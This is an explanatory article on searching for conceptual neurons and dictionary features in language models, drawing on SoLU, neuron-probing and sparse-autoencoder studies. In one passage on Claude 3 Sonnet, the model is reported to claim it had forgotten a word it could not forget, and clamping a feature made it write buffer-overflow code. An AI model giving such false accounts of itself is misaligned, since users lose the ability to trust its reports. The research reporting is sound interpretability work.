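# Finding neurons for abstract concepts in the middle layers of larger language models

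## What the problem asks and the terms it uses

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal values, which steps produce its results. Much of this research concerns language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One basic task is to find out what the individual units of such a model respond to. Units that respond to one word or one file format are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to find a unit that responds to an idea however the text expresses it, and much harder to be sure that it does.

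In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts for newcomers to the field. Problem 9.2 reads in full, "Look for interesting conceptual neurons in the middle layers of larger models". A reader, Jay Bailey, then put the list into a table sortable by difficulty, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where the problem includes an example, the "numbers that refer to groups of people" neuron. That neuron comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), an Anthropic paper Nanda co-wrote. In Nanda's own description, the numbers *implicitly* describe groups of people.

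Nanda graded the problem A, his label for a good beginner problem that takes a few days to two weeks after some preparation, though he calls the grades very rough guesses. He also starred it to show that he was personally excited about it. The time estimate covers looking through neurons and trying inputs on the promising ones, but not reverse-engineering a neuron, a level of rigour he did not expect from these projects. In July 2024 he added a note that the list was fairly out of date, mainly because it leaves out sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

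Nanda did not define "conceptual", but the neighbouring problems narrow its meaning. They separately cover neurons that piece words together, neurons that spell words out, and context neurons, which stay active throughout a passage of one kind, such as computer code. A conceptual neuron, then, responds to what the text means or refers to, rather than to particular words or the kind of document.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

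A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. For example, "nappies" may be split into "n", "app" and "ies". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and sixty or more in some large ones. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them instead of overwriting them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

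A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes each position separately, through a wide row of nonlinear units. These units are the neurons, and the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. If r is the residual stream at one position, a neuron adds to it the vector

w_out · Act(w_in · r)

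Here w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, which has the same length as r. The product w_in · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The sum is large when r points in much the same direction as w_in and negative when it points the opposite way. Act is the nonlinear activation function. GPT-2 uses one called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones to nearly zero. Its output is the neuron's activation, which is what people mean when they say a neuron "fires" on a word. The activation scales w_out, a second fixed vector, so a neuron can move the residual stream only along one line, and the input determines how far. The output of the MLP layer is the sum of all its neurons' contributions.

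Each token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so words that come after a strong activation cannot have caused it. This is easy to forget when reading examples.

The gated neurons in newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma have a second input vector, so they instead add w_out · Act(w_gate · r) · (w_in · r) (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026). Both w_gate · r and w_in · r can be positive or negative, and a neuron may behave quite differently in each of the four combinations. *GLUScope*, the paper that describes these neurons, examines one in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". Its strongest activations had a clear link to "again" only where both products were negative, which happened 17% of the time; many of these fell on words like "once". The strongest activations showed no pattern where both products were positive, and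 a list of the largest positive activations would have shown only those cases.

### Why one neuron might mean something

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". A single neuron may represent a feature, or the feature may correspond to a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons.

Elhage and colleagues explain why single neurons are nonetheless worth studying. If the whole space of the residual stream were rotated, and the rotation undone in every set of weights that reads from it, the model would behave as before because everything around the stream is linear. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing. This is not true inside an MLP layer, where the activation function works on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input changes its output. The neurons therefore form a special set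 of axes (a "privileged basis"), and features have some tendency to line up with them.

Other pressures often outweigh that tendency. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In the standard example, one neuron in an image model responded to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most texts, a model can store many of them in these overlapping directions with only occasional interference.

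For problem 9.2, this means that failing to find a neuron for sadness does not show that the model lacks the concept, and a neuron that responds to sadness may also respond to other things. Researchers disagree about how useful it is to study single neurons. Gerstner and Schütze recount how many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of superposition, though in recent studies these did not always beat simpler methods. Gerstner and Schütze see room for a middle position, in which a feature typically corresponds to a small group of neurons and sometimes to just one. On that view, it is reasonable to search for concept neurons but not to expect one for every concept.

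### Why the middle layers, and why larger models

The advice to look in the middle is based on a rough account of what neurons do at each depth. Elhage and colleagues looked through neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers. Near the input, they found neurons that assemble tokens into words. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing", and three others respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Near the output, they found neurons that do the reverse and turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next, on the way to spelling "stragglers". They found neurons for more abstract things in between, such as clauses that describe music, and the one for numbers of people. Nanda built on this account, comparing the early neurons to an animal's sensory neurons and the late ones to its motor neurons, with the conceptual work in the middle.

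This scheme is a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues called it "very preliminary" and said they had not tried to be systematic. They gave examples from each depth but no count of how many conceptual neurons each depth holds. They drew the examples from models with an unusual activation function, designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Neither they nor Nanda said at which layer the middle begins. The search can test the scheme. If conceptual neurons turned up just as often in the third layer as in the thirtieth, the advice to search the middle layers would be wrong.

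The case for larger models goes back partly to CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI system that learned to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports units in CLIP that respond to a concept in both pictures and writing. One responds both to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". OpenAI's own account, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a famous earlier finding of a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Elhage and colleagues noticed some of the same types in their language models, including neurons for famous people and for regions of the world.

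Nanda listed the search for language-model counterparts of CLIP's more abstract neurons as a separate problem, with Christmas, sadness, teenagers and anime among the examples. He graded it B, which means it would take at least several weeks. He thought there was a decent chance that such features occur only in much larger models, in which case the project "may be doomed". He advised concentrating on the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters. That is tiny by present standards, and the largest model Elhage and colleagues examined already had 50 billion. Failing to find these neurons in GPT-2 XL would therefore be weak evidence about whether today's models have them.

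*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, mildly encouraging result. Images were fed through an adapter into GPT-J, a 28-layer model trained only on text, and a neuron in layer 14 was found to detect horses. A horse is much less abstract than sadness, but no particular wording can explain the neuron's response to a picture.

### Neuroscope

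Nanda built a website called Neuroscope to make the search possible without much equipment. It has a page for every neuron in a range of models, showing the neuron's top activating examples, which are the 20 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, that activated it most strongly. In *DeepDecipher*, Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) count 25 models on the site, including four versions of GPT-2, three models from the Pythia family and a number of small models. To find the examples, Nanda ran 9 billion tokens through each model trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 2 billion through each model trained on the Pile, a more mixed collection.

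Some neurons respond to very odd patterns. One neuron in a one-layer model responds to "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. After spotting a pattern like this, the searcher is supposed to load the neuron into an interactive version of the tool and type in new text to try to prove the pattern wrong.

Gerstner and Schütze note that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models. The site Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, drawing partly on Neuroscope's data. It has since grown into a much larger platform, though Gerstner and Schütze point out that its design does not centre on neurons.

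The more serious problem is that top activating examples can mislead as evidence. Twenty texts out of 9 billion tokens are about two millionths of the text the neuron processed. A searcher can easily conclude that a neuron for forks responds to cutlery in general, or that a neuron for fiction responds only to romance novels because the sample happened to contain mostly romances. The pattern can also depend on which texts are searched. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a neuron in BERT, an older Google model, that showed a different pattern in each collection of text, each convincing on its own. In one collection the neuron seemed to respond to song lyrics, in Wikipedia to historical events, and in books to people taking things out of containers.

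### Five questions for every case

A page of matching examples is not enough evidence that a neuron represents an abstract concept. The same is true for a feature that lies along a direction in activation space.

1. Does the response survive a change of wording? A unit for an idea should respond to synonyms and paraphrases. The edits have to respect tokens as well as words. Nanda imagines a neuron that fires at the end of "E|iff|el| Tower". Deleting either word silences it, which seems to confirm a neuron for the Eiffel Tower, yet it might fire just as well with "el" replaced by something else.

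2. Does it tell apart two uses of the same word? Garde and colleagues searched a six-layer model for neurons that respond to "apple" and found eight: five for the company, two for the fruit and one they could not place. This is good evidence that the neurons register more than the word. It does not settle whether they register the meaning or just a few telltale neighbours, such as "iPhone", and so the question about wording still has to follow.

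3. Does it hold at weak activations as well as strong ones? Elhage and colleagues added a warning to their paper after publication: top examples show only what a neuron does when it activates strongly, and they had become less hopeful that this predicts the rest. One of them had sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". When the activations came from after a rescaling step that follows the nonlinearity in those models, unrelated text was much more common among the weak ones.

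4. Does changing the unit change the output as predicted? Researchers can set a neuron to zero or to its average (ablation), or scale it up or down (steering), and watch what the model writes. In a one-layer model they can skip this and read the effect on the next token straight from w_out. A neuron in the middle of a deep model acts largely through the layers above it, so for problem 9.2 there is no real substitute for intervening.

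5. In which layer does it lie? The number means little without the model's total, since layer 14 is halfway up GPT-J and near the bottom of a model with 64 layers. Even then the answer can be blurred. Several neurons may share one feature, and Nanda points out that they need not all sit in the same layer, provided that only later layers use the result.

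## A neuron for numbers that count people, and neurons for French text

Nanda's example neuron comes from models that Elhage and colleagues built to have readable neurons. They replaced the activation function, hoping that more features would each be represented by a single neuron instead of being spread over many. How much we can learn about ordinary models from this neuron depends partly on the effects of that change.

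### The softmax linear unit

GELU, the usual activation function, acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the layer's neurons. Softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. SoLU then multiplies each entry by its share. For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the shares are about 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024, so the output is roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU leaves a feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), to a quarter of its size.

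With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a whole vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance, and the largest SoLU model did as well as its ordinary counterpart. But the LayerNorm also undoes some of what SoLU does. If SoLU shrinks every entry of a vector tenfold, the LayerNorm scales them all back up. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this preserves features spread over many neurons whenever no single neuron dominates. They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could overlap features again.

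They then tested models of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, drawing 60 random neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart. Some of the paper's authors evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In the models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of the ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer models, 42% of the SoLU neurons and 33% of the ordinary neurons passed.

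With 60 neurons per model, that last gap is about 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be chance. It matters here because the 64-layer model is the largest of the five, and problem 9.2 asks about larger models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they also allow that SoLU may help less in deep models. The pass rate also depends on the evaluator. One of the three was less willing to ignore small activations and passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. The paper reports results by model size, not by layer, so it gives no separate figure for the middle layers.

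Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) later tried to design models with readable neurons by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they report finding neurons for simple concepts in Python code, in circuits about 16 times smaller than those of comparable ordinary models. These weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

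### What is known about the people-counting neuron

Elhage and colleagues describe the neuron in one sentence and one captioned figure. According to the caption, it appears to fire on numbers, whether numerals or words, "when and only when the number enumerates people". They do not give its layer, index or model, saying only that their examples come from a mix of the 16-, 24-, 40- and 64-layer models. Anthropic has not released those models, so outsiders cannot test the neuron on their own sentences. Nanda has released smaller SoLU models of his own, and one of them may well contain a similar neuron, but that would not confirm the original result.

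The evidence answers few of the five questions. The neuron responds to both numerals and number words, which is some evidence that it represents an abstract concept, since "12" and "twelve" are different tokens. The more interesting claim is that it activates only when a number counts people, but the paper doesn't tally how it responds to numbers that count other things. The paper also doesn't ablate this neuron or examine its weak activations separately, and it gives the neuron's location only as "the middle layers". Elhage and colleagues say they would not stand behind their theories of most of these neurons with high confidence.

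Outsiders can examine something similar in Google's open Gemma models. Neuronpedia lists a dictionary feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2B IT with the machine-written label "numerical quantities of people". This feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder found, not a neuron. Another dictionary feature, at layer 34 of the larger Gemma 2 27B, has two different machine-written labels on Neuronpedia. One is "people counts", and the other describes counts and measurements in general, especially populations, seating capacities and other large figures. It is hard to choose between the labels from examples alone, because the number of seats in a stadium is also, in effect, a number of people.

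### How to test such a neuron

The tests that follow are an illustration; Elhage and colleagues report nothing like them for this neuron.

Two prompts can test this neuron only if they differ before the number, because the model processes text from left to right. In "12 nurses" and "12 needles", the model has not yet processed the noun when it reaches "12", so the activation there is identical if the preceding words are the same. "The crash killed 12" and "The crash destroyed 12" are a fair test, because only the verb differs and the neuron should fire on the first "12" but not the second.

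This also means that "when and only when" cannot be literally true. In "There were 12", the text so far doesn't determine whether people or chairs come next. At most, the neuron can indicate that the number probably counts people.

Even a clean result on the crash sentences would leave other readings open. The neuron might respond only to casualty figures in news reports. Or it might fire wherever a word for people, such as "passengers", is likely to come next, which would make it more like the late neurons that prepare the output. These sentences help to separate the three readings, each of which predicts a different pattern at the last word:

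| Text so far | Number counts people | Casualty figure | Word for people likely next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash killed 12 | fires | fires | fires |
| The crash destroyed 12 | silent | silent | silent |
| The bride invited 12 | fires | silent | fires |
| Forty nurses applied, and the hospital hired 12 | fires | silent | weak or silent |
| The ferry carried a group of | silent | silent | fires |

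It would be worth adding "The girl had just turned 12", where the number is close to a person but counts years.

A larger test needs a score. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it catches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 numbers, of which 200 count people, and the neuron fires on 180 of those and on 120 others. Its precision is 180/300 = 0.6, its recall is 180/200 = 0.9, and its F1 is 0.72. A neuron that fired on every number would have an F1 of 0.33. Plain accuracy is less useful because this neuron classifies 860 of the 1,000 numbers correctly, only 60 more than a neuron that never fired.

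*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses these measures to work out what a neuron represents. High recall with low precision, as in this example, suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label, perhaps any number in a story about people. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as casualty figures alone.

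The choice of counterexamples can greatly change a neuron's score. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in a random sample of other text to lower the score. Similarly, if the counterexamples for the people-counting neuron were random words, any neuron for numbers would score well, so the counterexamples have to be numbers that don't count people.

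### Why the strongest examples mislead

In the worked example, 120 of the neuron's 300 firings are wrong. If none of these is among the 20 strongest, a page of the top 20 activating examples will make the neuron look as if it fires only on numbers that count people.

In layer 1 of a small model called Pythia 70M, Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron that is nearly as misleading. It fires on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". But in 16 of the top 20 examples that Nanda's Neuroscope gathered for it from 10 billion tokens, it fires on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would probably have called it a neuron for a piece of a German word.

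The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the text collection is another warning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) attributes the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The effect also appeared in linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of neurons does not avoid it. However, the "neurons" in that paper were coordinates of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues would expect these to give mixed responses, because they have no special status among the directions in the residual stream. The BERT result is therefore weaker evidence about MLP neurons than it first appears. But the Pythia neuron is an MLP neuron, and its top examples are just as misleading.

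The examples that Elhage and colleagues interpreted show SoLU neurons' activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives the values after it. After the LayerNorm, the weak activations of the "left" and "right" neuron included some on unrelated text. A SoLU neuron can therefore seem more specific in its examples than it is in the model's computation, and this could be true of the people-counting neuron too.

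Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about top examples, which applies at least to designs like SoLU that deliberately push strong activations to be clean. They now think their blinded test is probably a poor guide for building monosemantic models.

### Searching for a chosen feature

Gurnee and colleagues chose a feature, labelled texts for it and looked for the neurons that best predicted the labels, rather than browsing neurons and guessing what they respond to. They used k-sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses a single neuron.

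A quick way to choose that neuron is to subtract each neuron's average activation on texts without the feature from its average on texts with it, and pick the neuron with the largest difference. This method and a much slower one designed to find the provably best choice both gave an average F1 of 0.83. A random neuron reached 0.57, so an F1 of 0.6 on these datasets is only slightly better than picking a neuron at random.

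"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Even the largest is small by today's standards, but the code and data are public, so others can check the neurons.

To find neurons for particular languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. Some neurons were active almost only on French. Because an average could hide that a neuron responded only to French nouns, they also recorded the activation on every token. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting the French neuron's activation to zero raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 8% on French text and barely changed it on other languages. No one has published a comparable test of the people-counting neuron.

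In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a smaller effect is not surprising. The comparison is also loose because the 0.2% may not refer to French. The context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show from the largest model identify the source of a document.

A follow-up, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), examines how a similar neuron for German affects the output. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. It also enables other circuits that complete particular sequences of German tokens.

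### Is "French" a concept?

Under the definition used for problem 9.2, "French" is a kind of text. Translating the text into English keeps its meaning but stops the neuron from firing, so the neuron belongs with the context neurons, which Nanda listed separately.

The French neuron also fires on French names, and on other tokens strongly linked to France, in text that is not French, so it may represent something closer to "connected with France". The parliamentary proceedings are also similar in style and subject, so the probe could have picked up something other than language. Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron is probably monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove. Proving it would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

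The context neurons support the advice to look in the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found most of them. One in layer 6 of a 16-layer model fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. In early layers, the model instead recognised phrases such as "social security" by combining several neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding three of these neurons' activations together separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

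### Athletes, falsehoods and larger models

The athlete neurons come closer to what Nanda asked for. Gurnee and colleagues labelled athletes' names by sport and found single neurons that distinguished the sports. They then averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons turned out to represent a sport in general, responding to its athletes' names and to other words connected with it. The hockey neuron, however, seemed to be a neuron for Canada. The two are easy to confuse in a list of athletes' names because so many hockey players are Canadian.

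A neuron for everything to do with baseball responds to many different words on the same subject, so there is a reasonable case for calling it conceptual. It is less clear whether the model relies on such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons for people's gender, for their occupation and for whether they were alive, and the model's answers changed very little. Earlier layers may already have computed these facts, or other neurons may also encode them.

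They also looked for a neuron for falsehood, one of the most abstract features they tried, but did not find one. Probes limited to a few neurons did poorly at separating true statements from false ones. Accuracy reached 90% only with about 1,024 neurons, and even then they suspected the probe was detecting a reaction to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

Facts about people, and some kinds of context, had their own neurons only in larger models, which fits Nanda's advice to search them. But a larger model can also have several neurons where a smaller one has one. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model, but separate neurons for individual characters in a larger one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words in capitals may split similarly, with different neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for people shouting online. Numbers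 of people could also split, into casualties, attendance figures and staff sizes. A neuron that fires only on casualties might then be one part of the concept Nanda described, and a search for a single people-counting neuron in a very large model could fail even though the model represents the concept in more detail.

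## Dictionary features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Superposition may be why Gurnee and colleagues found no neuron for falsehood, and it led many researchers to look for directions instead of single neurons. The right directions are hard to find because activation space has infinitely many directions and nothing marks the ones the model uses. A sparse autoencoder picks out candidates based on the assumption that only a few directions matter for any one token.

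### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a model's vector at one token position. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every entry i in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a learned list of weights, b_i is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions d_i, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant vector c:

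x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + f_2 ‖d_2‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with activation and is weighted by λ. Training does not use a predefined list of concepts.

Suppose x has only two coordinates and equals (3, 4), c and every b_i are zero, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With encoder weights of (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the three sums are −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into activations of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly x. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions would also rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so training favours the single feature.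 Lowering its activation from 5 to 4.9 adds a squared error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.98, for a total loss of 0.99. The penalty therefore makes these autoencoders systematically underestimate activations.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Earlier work had used much smaller models, including one with a single layer. The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

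All three dictionaries describe the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if a feature is spread across several of them. Templeton and colleagues chose the halfway point because they expected to find abstract features there, citing Elhage and colleagues' work on SoLU models among other papers. Their success in the middle layer is therefore not independent evidence that the middle is the best place to look.

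### Four abstract features

One dictionary feature responds to errors in code. Templeton and colleagues noticed it firing on "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a short Python function. It fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence giving directions, so it does not respond to typos in general. It also fired on division by zero, on invalid input to a function and on code asserting that 1 equals 2, though these errors share no wording.

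Scaling Monosemanticity tested how a code error feature affects Sonnet's output by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a multiple of the highest value observed. With the feature clamped at three times that maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for a function that had no error. At minus five times the maximum, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. When the input also ended with an extra code prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt. The paper suggests that Sonnet probably has many other features for errors, so this one probably covers only part of the concept.

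A feature for addition gives the clearest evidence that a unit can respond to one use of a word but not another. It fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplies them. It fires even if "bar" only calls another function that adds them. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, Sonnet was asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

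The feature for inner conflict is harder to capture with a list of words. The passages that activate it most strongly include one about a man in "a terrible quandary", and the features with the most similar directions concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. Templeton and colleagues found the inner-conflict feature active when they asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet wrote that it had forgotten the word, which is impossible for a model of this kind. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and wrote that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, so although the experiment shows that the inner-conflict feature can change what Sonnet writes, it is weak evidence that the feature represents inner conflict.

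The researchers did not run every test on every feature. A feature for insecure code has the best evidence across different kinds of input. It fires on vulnerable code, on general discussion of security vulnerabilities and on pictures of people getting past security measures, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation made Sonnet write C code with a buffer overflow. The clearest test across human languages used a much more concrete feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

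The dictionary also contained a feature for sadness, one of the concepts on Nanda's list. Given a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", Sonnet gives "sad" a higher probability than "happy". The two features whose removal most affected this difference were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness and grief. This is better causal evidence than most of the steering results, because removing a feature tests the activation the model produced, whereas clamping often forces the feature far outside its normal range.

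### The comparison with neurons

Templeton and colleagues tested whether each of these features simply mirrored one neuron, in which case the dictionary would add nothing. They took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and correlated each one's activations with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also looked at what the best-matching neurons responded to and found almost no resemblance in meaning to the features.

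A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature. The two are still related, since unrelated units should correlate at close to zero over a large sample of text. A correlation this weak is about what one would expect if many neurons each contributed a little to the feature.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also compared how easy neurons and features are to interpret. In a manual review of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. For another 100 of each, a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each neuron or feature and then used it to predict activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features.

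A search limited to neurons would therefore miss most of the features in this Sonnet dictionary. But the comparison used random neurons, while problem 9.2 is about finding interesting ones. Even if most neurons in a layer are unreadable, a few could still be interesting. Neurons also do better in some other comparisons. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from dictionary features.

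### Names taken from the strongest examples

Researchers usually interpret dictionary features, like neurons, from the texts that activate them most strongly, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Most of a feature's activations are much weaker than the ones in those texts. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of the bridge feature, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label fits exactly. Strong activations scored well, and weaker ones scored lower. On one reading of the results, most of the texts that activate the feature have nothing to do with the bridge.

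Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They add that setting the weakest ones to zero can make features more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. Weak activations also often occur on inputs related to the feature's label. The bridge feature, for example, activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activations might reflect the model's uncertainty, a flaw in the dictionary or a slightly wrong label, and the study does not establish which.

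The reply is reasonable for a single feature, but activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter most. In one prompt, Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, and the feature for California, an obvious step towards "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activation. Features below the top of the list are therefore not all noise.

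The scores measure something like precision but not recall, which Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring and expect to be harder to measure for more abstract concepts. Sonnet can list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary they found features for only about 60% of them. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest, so the number of "concepts" depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

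Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give more reasons for caution. They treat a concept as a set of examples and show that features and human concepts need not match one to one. For example, several features may cover tigers, and one of them may also cover cars. They also prove that no finite combination of standard sparse-autoencoder features can separate certain concepts from everything else, so a bigger dictionary does not always solve the problem. Their experiments used artificial data and embeddings of photographs and reviews, not the internal vectors of a chat model.

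In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) searched Google's Gemma 3 models for features that track how strongly people associate a noun with things like emotion, social life or time. For most of these dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. On Neuronpedia, which covers only some layers, the best feature for time had a correlation of 0.37, and a language model described it as responding to "value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks" rather than to time. Steering with the best social feature raised the share of social properties that the model listed for a word by 14.7%, but most other effects were much smaller. Chlapanis and colleagues treat these results as exploratory and warn that a concept missing from a dictionary may still be present in the model.

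*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how a few extremely large values in a model's vectors can distort reconstruction figures. For 44 published dictionaries, it reports the error on the "content" of the vectors separately from the total error.

### Does abstraction peak in the middle?

A dictionary trained at one depth cannot show that other depths contain fewer abstract features. Researchers have to compare layers to show that, for example by looking for features that several human languages share. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, uses attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another from input to output. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines language-specific and language-independent circuits, and that the latter are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. This is more direct evidence for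 Nanda's advice to search larger models than for his advice to search the middle layers.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares layers at different depths in models trained on different proportions of English and four other languages. The early and late layers mostly held circuits specific to one language, while the middle layers held shared ones, but determiners and prepositions, such as "the" and "of", stayed largely language-specific throughout. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B showed a partly similar pattern on an antonym task in several languages. Neurons for the word's meaning were in the early and middle layers, and neurons for the prompt's language were most common at the end of the model.

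*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a less clear pattern in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by two to eight languages were concentrated in the middle to late layers, as were language-specific features. Features shared by nine to fifteen languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. If sharing is a measure of abstraction, the most abstract features in this model came relatively early. But a feature for digits or punctuation would also be active in all fifteen languages, so sharing alone doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept.

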